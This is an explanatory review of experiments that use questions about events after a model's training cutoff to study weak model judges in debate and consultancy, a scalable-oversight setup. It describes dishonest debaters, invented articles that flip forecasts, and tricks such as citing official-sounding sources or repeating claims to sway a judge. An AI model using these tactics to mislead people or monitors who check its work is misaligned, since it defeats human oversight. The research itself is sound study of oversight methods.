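# Questions about events after a training cutoff as knowledge gaps for model judges

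## Why a model judge should not already know the answer

A model judge is a language model that decides which of several answers or claims is correct. Developers use model judges to grade the output of other models. Researchers also use them in place of people in experiments on scalable oversight, a research area motivated by the worry that people will have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, on questions they could not settle alone. Having a weak model judge a strong one is a cheap way to imitate that situation, and experimenters can repeat it thousands of times.

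For the imitation to work, the experimenter has to know the answer and the judge must not. This is hard to arrange because language models are trained on a large part of what people have written. One solution is to ask about events after the model's training cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Developers often publish a date (the stated cutoff), and outsiders can estimate one by testing the model on dated facts (the measured cutoff), but the two may differ. A post-cutoff question is one whose answer became known only after the judge's training cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of whether a certain country will enter a recession by the last quarter of 2023. A model with later training data may recall the outcome, while a model whose data ends earlier has to reason about it. News events, election results, resolved forecasts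 and new research papers supply such questions, and using them doesn't require altering the model. The knowledge gap is the difference between what the judge knows about a question and what is known to the models, or contained in the documents, that inform it.

Most of the experiments use one of two procedures. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a judge chooses between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, on the premise that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. In a consultancy, one model argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to accept it, often after asking questions. Experimenters usually assign the right answer half of the time, so a judge that always accepts the consultant's answer scores 50%. For comparison with both procedures, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also had the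 judge answer without help in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). A judge's no-context accuracy is the share of questions it gets right with no passage, argument or search tool.

### What prior knowledge does to the measurement

A judge that knows the answer can ignore the arguments. Its accuracy after a debate then mostly reflects what it learned in training, and a poor debate procedure may score nearly as well as a good one.

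Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, with one true and one false statement in each pair. In one pair, the true statement is that the supercomputer Frontier became the first public exascale machine in 2022, and the false one is that it became the first public petascale machine that year. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair over three rounds, each arguing for one statement. Each judge picked a statement before reading the debate and again afterwards.

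The debates covered topics that the general public was unlikely to know, and their 92 human judges started at 41.3% accuracy. This is below the 50% expected from guessing because about half of the judges held a false general belief about the topic (for example, that exascale computers do not exist yet), and the false statements followed from that belief. The language models started far higher. The table gives accuracy in per cent for judges that received no instruction about what to believe. The room for improvement is 100 minus the starting accuracy.

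| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change (points) | Room for improvement (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 41.30 | 57.61 | +16.3 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85 | 90.40 | +5.6 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26 | 78.95 | −6.3 | 14.7 |
| GPT-4o | 86.36 | 84.85 | −1.5 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84 | 91.33 | −0.5 | 8.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93 | 95.96 | +3.0 | 7.1 |

Only the human judges and GPT-5.2 improved by a statistically significant amount. Gains are harder to detect when a judge starts with high accuracy. Gemini 3 Flash got only 14 of 198 judgements wrong before the debates. It then corrected six of them and made no new errors, but this improvement was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = .16). Raw gains can also be misleading because judges who start with higher accuracy have less room to improve. GPT-5.2 gained about a third as many points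 as the human judges, but this was 37% of its possible gain, compared with 28% for the humans.

Counting individual judgements helps explain the fall in Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy. The percentages correspond to 162 right answers and 28 wrong ones before the debates. Afterwards, the model had changed 17 of the right answers (10%) and corrected five of the wrong ones (18%). Wrong answers were therefore more likely to change, and accuracy fell only because the model had started with many more right ones. At the same rates, a judge that began at 50% would have gained between three and four points, so the direction of the change depended on how much the judge knew at the start. However, five corrections are too few to support a firm conclusion, and a judge's error rate on things it half remembers may not carry over to things it has never encountered.

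Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that the models had little room to improve because the facts were probably in their training data, and that debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks. But room to improve does not explain everything, because a judge must also weigh the arguments well to benefit from it. Three small open models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, began between 68% and 74% accuracy and all became less accurate, Gemma by 25 points. Much of the loss came from the order of the arguments. After the debates, Gemma was right 68% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 27% when it came second.

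The team also tried to simulate ignorance with prompts, telling half of the judges to hold a true general belief about the topic and half to hold a false one. Average starting accuracy fell to between 50% and 54%, as intended. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%, but did not change Claude Sonnet 4's. However, telling a model to hold a false belief is not the same as using a model that lacks the facts. The prompt asked judges to answer from the assigned perspective but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, and Carro and colleagues concede that some of the change in accuracy may reflect how each model balanced these two instructions.

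In the consultancies, human accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale. The accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 without an assigned belief fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. The model's initial accuracy was again so high that the experiment mainly measured how easily a lone advocate can talk a judge out of a correct answer it already had.

### Hiding a story from the judge

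Earlier researchers dealt with the problem by withholding a document from the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, limited to science-fiction stories of roughly 7,000 tokens (word pieces). Only the debaters could read the story. Each question came with two answers, the correct one and the "best distractor", which was the wrong answer that human annotators had found most tempting. Debaters could quote from the story, and a simple program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text word for word. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

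Two baselines bracket the result. A judge that saw only the question and the two answers scored 48% if it was a language model and 60% if it was human. A model judge that could read the whole story scored 92.5%. Debate brought model judges to 76% and human judges to 88%, against 54% and 78% for consultancy. To express such results on a common scale, Khan and colleagues used a measure with the name "performance gap recovered":

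(accuracy with the procedure − no-context accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with the full text − no-context accuracy)

For the model judge, this gives (75.6 − 48) ÷ (92.5 − 48), or 62%, for debate and about 13% for consultancy. The denominator is 44.5 points. For Carro and colleagues' proprietary judges, it would be only 7 to 15 points, even assuming a perfect score was possible.

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) used the same method, showing the full story only to the debaters, and had them argue for the right answer exactly half of the time. Kenton and colleagues extended the method to other datasets in which an article contains the answer. On those tasks, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate than when answering unaided, though judges did better still when they read the article themselves.

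Khan and colleagues hid fictional stories from the judges so that real-world knowledge could not influence them. The drawback is that a person overseeing an AI system does have such knowledge, some of it useful and some out of date, and has to combine it with what the system reports. Questions about recent events let the judge use background knowledge while still leaving out the decisive fact. They also avoid another problem with the stories, which is that the stories and their questions are public. Later models may have trained on them, so an experimenter has to repeat the no-context test with every new judge.

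### An information gap and a capability gap

Khan and colleagues distinguish two advantages debaters can have over a judge. With an information gap, the debaters can see something the judge cannot, and the debaters and judge may all be the same model. With a capability gap, everyone sees the same material, but the debaters are better models. They tested both, along with a setup that had neither gap, and found that debate helped only with the information gap.

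In the symmetric trials, GPT-4 debated GPT-4 before a GPT-4 judge on ten standard benchmarks. On every benchmark except TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, accuracy was lower than when GPT-4 answered directly. GPT-4 could already answer more than 70% of the questions in these benchmarks unaided, so Khan and colleagues moved to GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which it scored under 40%. On GPQA, the debaters did not know enough to build a persuasive case. To test a capability gap, they had GPT-4 debate before the weaker Claude 2, which did no better on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU with the arguments than without them. Khan and colleagues suspected that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments to benefit.

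They argue that the information gap works because a judge without the story has to rely on the debaters, whereas a judge with knowledge of its own can "disregard the debate transcript entirely". Since the gap does not depend on the judge being weak, the experimenter can also use the most capable model available as the judge, which makes a failure less likely to come from poor reading.

The negative finding about capability gaps has since needed revision. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate without hiding any information from the judge. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The judge was scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its performance on correct and incorrect solutions. Compared with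 a consultancy in which the proposer defended its own solution, adding the critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and had no effect in the other two. The critic helped where it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and where the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Five pairings are a small sample, but they show that debate can help without hidden information.

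An information gap is still the easier of the two to create and measure, but it covers only part of the problem it stands for. Kenton and colleagues object that future systems will differ from people in reasoning and other abilities, as well as in what they know.

### How to build a post-cutoff experiment

A post-cutoff experiment creates an information gap by asking about events after the judge's training cutoff. Few researchers have yet run a full experiment that ends in a debate, so the steps described below come from work on fact-checking and question answering as well as debate research.

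The choice of judge comes first because the judge's training cutoff determines which facts are eligible. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) chose GPT-4o-mini, whose training data end in October 2023, and followed fact-checked claims up to August 2025. That gave them 22 months of events to ask about. A newer model would probably read arguments better but would leave a shorter period to ask about.

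The experimenter then collects facts from after the cutoff, each with a dated source. Experimenters can later use the date to check which newer judges the question may still suit. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, start from an existing collection of questions about dated news events and recommend storing the date, the answers, the passages and the exact model version together.

Each fact needs a true answer and a false one that someone who doesn't know the fact could believe. One question in Lai and Huang's set is about the caucus that two members of the US Congress tried to form in April 2021. The true answer is the America First Caucus, and the false one is the "Freedom First Caucus". If the false answer were absurd, the judge could find the true one by elimination. *FinCutBench* (2026), a test of financial knowledge by date, notes that multiple-choice questions in general have this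 weakness, since some of the measured accuracy may come from inferring the answer from the options. Style can also reveal the answer. Guo and colleagues took their 40 true claims from news outlets and official sources, had GPT-4o write the 240 false ones, and kept the two kinds similar in length. Lai and Huang had one model write both the true and the false passages, in a common news style and at matched length, which removes more of the difference in style.

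A second reason to use a tempting falsehood is that the model defending it is less likely to concede. Khan and colleagues found that models which had to defend a wrong answer often conceded mid-debate, which inflates the judge's accuracy without testing whether the judge can weigh a dispute. Using the best distractor as the wrong answer reduced the problem, because the story usually contained something quotable in its favour.

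Next, the arguing models receive the documents, but the judge does not. The designer has to decide what the model on the wrong side may read. If it gets a forged article, it can quote as freely as its opponent, and a judge that does not know about the event can do little more than decide which account is more plausible. Khan and colleagues gave both debaters the same genuine text and let the judge see which quotations were real. When they removed the quotations and left only the arguments, the judge's accuracy fell. They acknowledge that without verified evidence, a debater on the wrong side could invent an alternative story and the judge would have no way to detect it.

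Before any argument takes place, the experimenter measures no-context accuracy with the same judge and the same questions. The score that indicates ignorance depends on the question format. The six models Lai and Huang tested correctly answered between 1.3% and 10.0% of open questions about news events after their cutoffs. With two options, guessing gives 50% on average. On 100 independent two-option questions, a judge that is guessing will score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so a score of 57% doesn't establish whether the judge knows any of the answers. If the judge states probabilities, the Brier score serves the same purpose. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (0 or 1). Lower is better, and a judge that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

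The debate or consultancy runs only after this. Each arguing model should defend the true answer in half of the sessions, and the judge should see the arguments in both orders, because order affected Gemma. In a final run, the judge reads the documents itself, which provides the upper limit that the performance-gap formula requires.

### Three conditions for each question

The design works only if the judge's training data does not contain the answer, the judge cannot infer it, and it does not leak.

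Dating a fact after a model's training cutoff does not guarantee that the fact was absent from its training data. *FinCutBench* assigns each fact to a month by its earliest verifiable public date, but acknowledges that some facts had circulated earlier through professional channels. Lai and Huang use event dates only to sort questions into periods, and rely on the no-context test to determine whether a given model can answer a given question. Instructed ignorance, or telling a model to answer as if it knew nothing after a certain date, does not meet the condition of absence from training, because the later data have already shaped the model.

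A judge can sometimes answer a question about an event after its training cutoff by trend inference, which means reaching the right answer from what was known before the cutoff, such as polls, schedules or base rates. Guo and colleagues asked their judge model what basis it had for assessing each claim. For 108 of the 240 false claims it reported no reliable factual basis, and for 122 it reported relevant general knowledge of the topic, although every event happened after its cutoff. The human judges who scored 60% on Khan and colleagues' questions without seeing the story had not read it beforehand either, as far as anyone knows. The question and the two answers were enough for them to do better than chance. No-context accuracy measures inference and memory together, without separating them. This is useful for choosing questions, because either one lets the judge answer without relying on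 the arguments.

A leak is any route by which a later fact reaches a judge that is supposed not to know it. Search tools can leak facts, and so can the question itself. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a company that shuts down after the model's cutoff. Someone who writes questions from later news reports will find few articles about the company's later results and so will rarely ask about them. A question about those results therefore hints that the company survived. The paper proposes keeping only questions for which the experimenter could have verified every possible outcome. A question's wording can reveal even more. For example, asking who replaced a minister reveals that the minister left.

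## How a judge without the facts treats one account and two opposing ones

A judge that cannot answer a question from memory has to decide how far to trust what it reads, which is one account in a consultancy and two opposing accounts in a debate. Most of the evidence on this comes from question answering, fact-checking and forecasting, where nobody argues back, and from debates about fictional places.

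### One passage about an unfamiliar event

Lai and Huang used FutureBench, their set of 3,629 dated questions about news events, to test how models treat a single account. Of these, 1,827 concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the stated cutoffs of the five models that answered them. Six models with stated cutoffs between June and October 2024 answered the other 1,802, which concern events from November 2024 to April 2026.

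For every question, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote three passages. The true passage supports the right answer, the false passage supports a planted wrong answer, and the insufficient passage supports neither. A program checked that the true passage contained the right answer, that the false one contained only the planted answer, and that the insufficient one contained neither. In 97% of cases, Gemini wrote the false passage as a new account of the planted answer. The other false passages came from changing a number or a name.

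Each model first answered without a passage and could abstain if it lacked the answer. In this test, GPT-5.1 got 78% of the older questions and 4.6% of the newer ones right.

The models then answered the same questions with each passage in turn. The baseline prompt told them to use both the passage and their own knowledge, warned that the passage might be wrong, and told them to abstain if neither source was enough. Gemini sorted the replies into right answers, planted answers, abstentions and other errors. The table gives the results, in per cent, for the newer questions. The last column is the highest score a model could have reached if half the passages were true and half false.

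| Model | No passage: right | False passage: planted answer | True passage: right | Highest possible score, even mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.3 | 93.4 | 82.7 | 45 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.8 | 88.8 | 82.0 | 47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4.8 | 94.1 | 86.6 | 46 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4.6 | 92.0 | 86.9 | 47 |
| o4-mini | 10.0 | 80.5 | 86.2 | 53 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.8 | 71.6 | 71.6 | 50 |

Suppose GPT-5.1 reads 100 true passages and 100 false ones. It answers about 87 questions correctly with the true passages. With the false passages, it gives the planted answer 92 times, so it gets at most eight right. That makes at most 95 correct answers out of 200, or about 47%.

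The same arithmetic applies to consultancy, because the assigned answer is right half of the time. If refusing a false account counted as a correct verdict, GPT-5.1 would score about 47%, slightly worse than a judge that accepts everything. Four of the six models gave the planted answer after a false passage more often than they gave the right answer after a true one. Lai and Huang note that a passage can contain the right words without clearly supporting the answer, and their automatic checks would miss such cases. The difference therefore need not mean that the models find falsehoods more convincing.

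A FutureBench passage reads like a news report and gives the model no particular reason for suspicion, whereas a consultant openly argues for one answer and often takes questions from the judge. Even so, judges show a similar weakness when they face an open advocate. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen-2.5-7B judged claims about Covid and the climate. Both became more accurate when a lone consultant argued for the right answer and much less accurate when it argued for the wrong one. These topics were familiar, so the judges had some knowledge to check the consultant's claims against.

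### How much of the acceptance comes from ignorance

The older FutureBench questions help separate ignorance from a general habit of following the prompt. When given a false passage about an older event, GPT-5.1 gave the planted answer 43% of the time, compared with 92% for newer events. For o4-mini, the figures were 34% and 81%. The two sets of questions also differ in topic and difficulty, so this comparison does not prove that knowledge caused the difference.

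A comparison within the older set is more convincing. GPT-5.1 adopted the planted answer on 33% of the questions it had answered correctly without a passage, and on 76% of the others. Knowing the answer therefore protected GPT-5.1 considerably, but it protected some models much less. DeepSeek-V3, for example, adopted the planted answer on 63% of the questions it had answered correctly without a passage.

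Another prompt told the models to ignore outside knowledge and rely on the passage alone. GPT-5.1 then adopted 92.8% of the false answers to newer questions, almost exactly the same as under the baseline prompt, which allowed it to use its own knowledge. That permission made no practical difference because it had almost no knowledge to use on these questions. Claude 3.7 and o4-mini adopted false answers less often under the baseline prompt, and their rates rose by 17 and 14 percentage points under this one.

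Not every model accepts a lone account so readily, even when the account is true. Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, collected true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 from Wikipedia's page on current events. They kept only claims that postdated the cutoffs of all seven models they tested and that a model wrongly rejected when it had no evidence. They then supplied evidence from Wikipedia's cited references. With that evidence, Llama 3 8B accepted 97% of the claims and Qwen3-32B accepted 89%, but Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted only 26% and Phi-4 25%. DeepSeek-V3, which was also included in FutureBench, accepted 57%.

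The form of the question may explain part of the difference. Answering a FutureBench question requires a name, a date or some other detail, and the model's only candidate is the one in the passage. Sun and colleagues asked whether a claim was true, so a model could reject it without offering an alternative. A consultancy judge that must accept or reject an answer can do much the same, so it may be more sceptical than the FutureBench figures suggest.

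A sceptical model is not necessarily a good judge. All of the post-cutoff claims were true, so this part of the experiment cannot show whether Phi-4 and Gemini would have rejected false ones more often. Sun and colleagues also tested false evidence on older claims, and Llama 3 8B, which had accepted nearly every true report, changed about 70% of its correct verdicts when the evidence contradicted them. A model can therefore accept most true accounts simply because it accepts most accounts.

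### Abstention and instructions to check

A judge that lacks the facts and cannot assess the account it is given could decline to answer. FutureBench tests how often models do this when given insufficient passages, which offer them no answer. Under the baseline prompt, GPT-5.1 abstained on 60% of the newer questions, compared with 5% of the older ones. Claude 3.7 abstained most often on the newer questions, at 81%, and GPT-4.1 mini least often, at 27%. GPT-4.1 mini could answer fewer than one in twenty of these questions unaided, so when it did not abstain, it was probably guessing most of the time.

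The models could therefore sometimes identify questions they lacked the facts to answer, but they mostly stopped abstaining once a passage contained a specific answer, whether or not it was true.

Lai and Huang tried to make the models more careful with a prompt they call Verify. It instructs the model to check whether the passage is relevant, sufficient and consistent, to base its answer mainly on the passage, and to abstain if the passage is unreliable. The next table gives the percentage results on the newer questions, with the change from the baseline prompt in percentage points.

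| Model | False passage: planted answer | True passage: right | Highest possible score, even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.0 (−4.4) | 63.4 (−19.3) | 37 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.9 (−12.0) | 62.5 (−19.5) | 43 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.0 (−0.1) | 82.4 (−4.2) | 44 |
| GPT-5.1 | 91.2 (−0.7) | 78.0 (−8.9) | 43 |
| o4-mini | 94.2 (+13.7) | 83.7 (−2.5) | 45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60.9 (−10.7) | 56.0 (−15.6) | 48 |

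Only Claude 3.7, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 became clearly less likely to adopt a false answer, and they did so almost entirely by abstaining. In the 247 replies where Claude 3.7 stopped giving the planted answer, it abstained in 243 and answered correctly in four. With true passages, it also abstained in 290 cases where it had answered correctly under the baseline prompt. All six models lost more on the true passages than they gained on the false ones, so the highest possible score fell for every model.

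Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong verdict is than no verdict. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses some number of points. On an even mix of true and false passages, the Verify prompt would raise Claude 3.7's score if each wrong answer lost more than about 1.5 points (15.6 ÷ 10.7). For DeepSeek-V3, the loss would have to be more than about 4.4 points. An experimenter who forces the judge to choose between two answers prevents it from abstaining and will not see how often it would have done so.

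The checks in the Verify prompt were poorly suited to a question about events after the training cutoff, because a report of something that never happened can still be relevant, sufficient and consistent. To find the error, the model would need another source or some knowledge of the event.

The Verify prompt also combined two instructions, asking for a check and giving the passage priority. Lai and Huang separated them on the 902 newest questions, using five of the models. A prompt that told the models to prefer the passage, without any check, raised adoption of false answers to about 97% in all five. Switching from that prompt to Verify lowered adoption by between 1.8 points for o4-mini and 17.5 points for Llama 4. For o4-mini, the small benefit of checking did not offset the 15-point rise from giving the passage priority. The prompts also differed in other wording, so the comparison only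 roughly isolates the two instructions.

A prompt that warned the model about deliberate deception and told it to trust its own knowledge over the passage had a larger effect on o4-mini. It reduced the model's adoption of false answers from 82.3% to 75.2% on the 902 questions, but also reduced accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points. The same prompt was more useful on the older questions, where models had relevant knowledge to rely on, and restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers that each model had abandoned under Verify.

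### What the FutureBench passages leave out

FutureBench gives the model one passage with no publisher, author or link. A person reading about an unfamiliar event would normally check who reported it and whether anyone else had. The models could do neither, which may partly explain their high acceptance rates.

Gemini wrote the passages and also sorted most of the replies. GPT-5.1 agreed with 92% of Gemini's labels in a sample of 200 replies, but no person reviewed them. Invented details can be easier to narrate smoothly than real ones, and real news reports are often less tidy than Gemini's passages.

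Another problem is that a question about a recent news event can ask for an older fact. One question from April 2026 asks which office Justin Fairfax held in Virginia between 2018 and 2022. Another asks when Microsoft ended support for Windows 10, a date a model could have learned before the event. In both cases o4-mini answered correctly without a passage, kept its answer under the baseline prompt, and switched to the planted answer under Verify. Such questions are labeled post-cutoff, but a model can know the answers from training. The other questions will stop being post-cutoff as developers train newer models on later news.

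In 31 cases of this kind, Lai and Huang asked o4-mini to explain its existing knowledge before answering. It repeated the false answer in 27, and its explanations mentioned neither its earlier answer nor a conflict. A judge's written reasons may therefore not show that an account has displaced something the judge could otherwise have recalled.

A model can also repeat an answer from a passage without treating it as knowledge. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained small models to behave as if any statement in a marked part of the prompt were true. They generated documents that took each of many false facts for granted, then trained the models on those documents with the relevant fact placed in front. When they tested new facts, they counted a success only if the model acted on the fact without citing the prompt as its source.

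Sutradhar and Roger's facts included events dated after the model's cutoff, such as CERN's discovery of an imaginary "chrono force" in March 2026. For these facts, their method worked less well than a separate round of training on documents about each fact. They explain that the model had no prior knowledge of the events and so attributed the facts to the prompt. A model can accept a report about an unfamiliar event while still treating it as a report, even when it has no earlier belief to overcome. After-cutoff facts also had some of the weakest results when the questions assumed that the fact was false or when a user challenged the model's answer. This gives some reason to think an opponent could talk a judge out of believing a lone account, although most of the results come from a model with only eight billion parameters.

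### Two accounts with nothing to decide between them

When a judge is given only one account, its easiest course is to accept it. A second, opposing account removes that option. If the two are equally plausible and the judge has no information about the subject, it should report that it cannot tell which is right.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables about invented people, buildings, organisations and other entities. The two tables differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and the models were asked which value was correct. Even when the options included "Can't be answered", most models preferred one of the two values. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave that option an average probability of 2%, and all three OLMo-2 models gave it about 1% or less. Some larger models did better, but the probability did not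 always rise with size. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 gave it 59%, and the 72-billion version gave it 30%.

The models relied on whatever clues they had. Schuster and colleagues attached made-up sources to the tables and found that the models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals and social media users. That preference might be sensible for real events, but repeating the information from a less credible source could reverse it. A debater who names an official source or repeats a claim in every round could therefore gain an advantage whether or not the claim is true.

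Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, studied the same problem with real post-cutoff questions and newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models had to forecast share prices, sports results, political events and economic figures from news articles. Before the experiment, Zhang and Stadie asked each model about 20 dated events from 2026, and every model said it did not know any of the answers.

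A single invented article reversed between 74% and 82% of the forecasts that had pointed the other way. A genuine article in the same position changed the forecast only a third as often, so adding another document does not by itself explain the effect. The models were also poor at telling false news from real news. When Zhang and Stadie asked whether a passage was fabricated, the models labeled the invented articles as fabricated, but also nearly half of the genuine ones.

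When given two invented articles that pointed in opposite directions, the models made a confident forecast in the direction of one article, and it was more extreme than the forecast they had made without either. They acknowledged the conflict in their written reasoning, but their forecasts did not reflect it. Changing the order of the articles could reverse the forecast. In an experiment with a model judge, confidence is therefore a poor sign that the judge has resolved a disagreement.

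Forecasting differs from judging because a news article is only one piece of evidence about a future event, while a debater states what has already happened. The articles also did not respond to each other. In a debate, each side can attack the other's account, and any benefit should come from these attacks. The judge should give little weight to the debaters' confidence. Carro and colleagues, for example, told both debaters that winning was the main objective and did not allow either to concede.

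Elasky and colleagues show that a reply can help a judge who is able to check it. In their programming and logic tasks, a consultant defending its own solution made the judge more likely to endorse it, whether it was right or wrong. In the three model pairings where debate helped, replacing the consultant's defence with a debate that included a critic reduced the share of wrong solutions the judge endorsed by 7 to 10 points. Almost all of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. In the programming tasks, a second consultant did not produce the same gain, so the benefit did not come simply from giving the judge more to read.

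The critic could name an input on which a program would fail, and the judge could work through that example, but a judge cannot check a claim about who won an election last month in this way. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections. A judge without any facts about an event may have no alternative unless the debaters can quote documents that it has reason to trust.

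### Debates about invented worlds

In a 2026 online forum post, an experimenter described debates in which the judge began with no facts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three descriptions, each about a page long, of imaginary continents with states, political systems and histories. The experimenter used these to generate 106 questions, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. Answering each question required several facts from the description and some judgement about what they meant.

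One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economy relative to its rival's. The right answer was that the blockade had strengthened it, because the state developed its own iron industry while the rival lost 60% of its toll revenue. The wrong answer was based mainly on the loss of imported tin and the cost of developing a substitute.

Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, one honest and one dishonest, read the description and debated each question over three rounds. They held three debates per question, or 318 in total. Each of the two judges saw only the transcript. One was another copy of the same model, which created an information gap without a difference in ability, and the other was the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

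In some conditions the judge could also check a limited number of factual claims. It sent each claim to another copy of Llama 3.3 70B, which could read the description and classified the claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed. The design resembles Khan and colleagues' hidden stories, except that their program marked every quotation, while this judge had to choose which claims to check. The table shows the percentage of debates the dishonest debater won.

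| Judge | No checks | 1 check | 2 checks | 5 checks | 20 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.9 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.6 | 21.4 | 26.1 | 23.0 | not tested |

Without any checks, the larger judge chose the wrong side in about six of 318 debates. It did so in 28 with one check and 30 with two, an increase too large to attribute to chance. For the smaller judge, only the rise with two checks is clearly larger than random variation would usually produce. The perfect score with 20 checks comes from 39 debates. A judge that erred 1.9% of the time, as the larger judge did without checks, would make no errors in almost half of samples that size, so the result does not show that many checks are better than none.

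The experimenter read the transcripts of debates that the judge had decided correctly without checks and incorrectly with them. For the larger judge, the check had wrongly undermined the honest debater in about 60% of these cases. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text recorded the payment but did not mention a dispute, so the correct reply was that the text did not address the claim. The checking model instead replied "no", which made an essentially true statement look false.

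The smaller judge made a different mistake in about 80% of its cases. It checked a true but irrelevant statement from the dishonest debater, received confirmation, and took this as support for the dishonest conclusion. A better checking tool would reduce the first kind of error, but the second would remain even if every reply were accurate, because the judge has to know which facts matter to the question.

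The debate about the blockade helps explain why the judge's error rate was low without checks, even though it knew nothing about the worlds. The dishonest debater did not deny that iron output had grown or that the rival had lost toll revenue, but called the first fact misleading and the second a temporary setback. Both debaters had the same description, and when the dishonest one admits the main facts, the judge can decide the question by weighing them. An opponent that invented a different history would have been harder to answer.

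The answers may also have helped the judge. In the blockade question, the right answer contained dates and figures and the wrong one did not. The published results include no run in which the judge saw only the question and the two answers, so its accuracy without context is unknown. They also include no consultancy on the same questions. The models, the questions and the freedom to invent facts also differed from those in FutureBench, so the contrast between the 1.9% error rate here and the high acceptance of false passages there does not measure the benefit of hearing two sides.

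Invented worlds have practical advantages over news. For as long as the description of a world stays private, a judge cannot find the answer with a search tool or have learned it in training. If the description is published and later models train on it, the experimenter can write another world and give newer judges the same kind of test.

A drawback of the invented worlds is that one short description settles every factual dispute, and the judge has no relevant history to draw on. A judge of real events can consider whether an account fits what it knew before its cutoff, whether a named newspaper exists and whether several sources agree. Real reports are also incomplete, and early ones are sometimes wrong. A dishonest debater arguing about a recent event could quote a genuine report that later coverage corrected, and a tool that checked only the quotation's accuracy would confirm it.

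## True and false claims about events after a judge's training

Guo and colleagues measured how well a model can judge a claim about an unfamiliar event without other evidence. They mainly wanted to test a defence against misinformation, but they needed a judge that did not know the answers, and they took unusual care to check that it didn't. They showed GPT-4o-mini single claims about events after its October 2023 cutoff, without an article, a search tool or an opponent. The results therefore show, as a no-context test would, how a judge treats a claim before anyone has argued about it.

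### Eight events and 280 claims

The 240 false and 40 true claims cover eight events, with 30 false and five true claims for each. GPT-4o wrote each false claim in 7 to 25 words, using a short description of the event. The researchers verified half of the true claims against Wikipedia and the rest against news outlets and the websites of organisations such as the FBI. One true claim is that the collapse of the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore blocked most shipping to the port for about 11 weeks. Another is that more than 60 heads of state and government attended the 2024 meeting of the World Economic Forum in Davos.

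GPT-4o-mini rated how believable each claim was on a scale from 1 to 7. It rated every claim 50 times, each time as a different simulated US adult whose profile was based on a real person's survey answers. For each simulated adult, Guo and colleagues subtracted the mean rating of the false claims from the mean rating of the true ones. The average difference was 0.77 points out of a possible six. A judge that could not tell true claims from false ones would have a difference of zero.

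They also calculated how often a randomly chosen true claim received a higher rating than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50%, and GPT-4o-mini reached 68%. This score is easier to compare with debate experiments because it is roughly how accurate the judge would be at picking the true claim from random pairs.

The confidence intervals are narrow, but they reflect only the variation among simulated adults. All 50 were the same model rating the same claims about eight events, so the intervals do not show how much the results would change with other events.

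### Asking the judge what it knows

Sun and colleagues used only dates to decide which claims were new to a model. Guo and colleagues also questioned the model in two stages.

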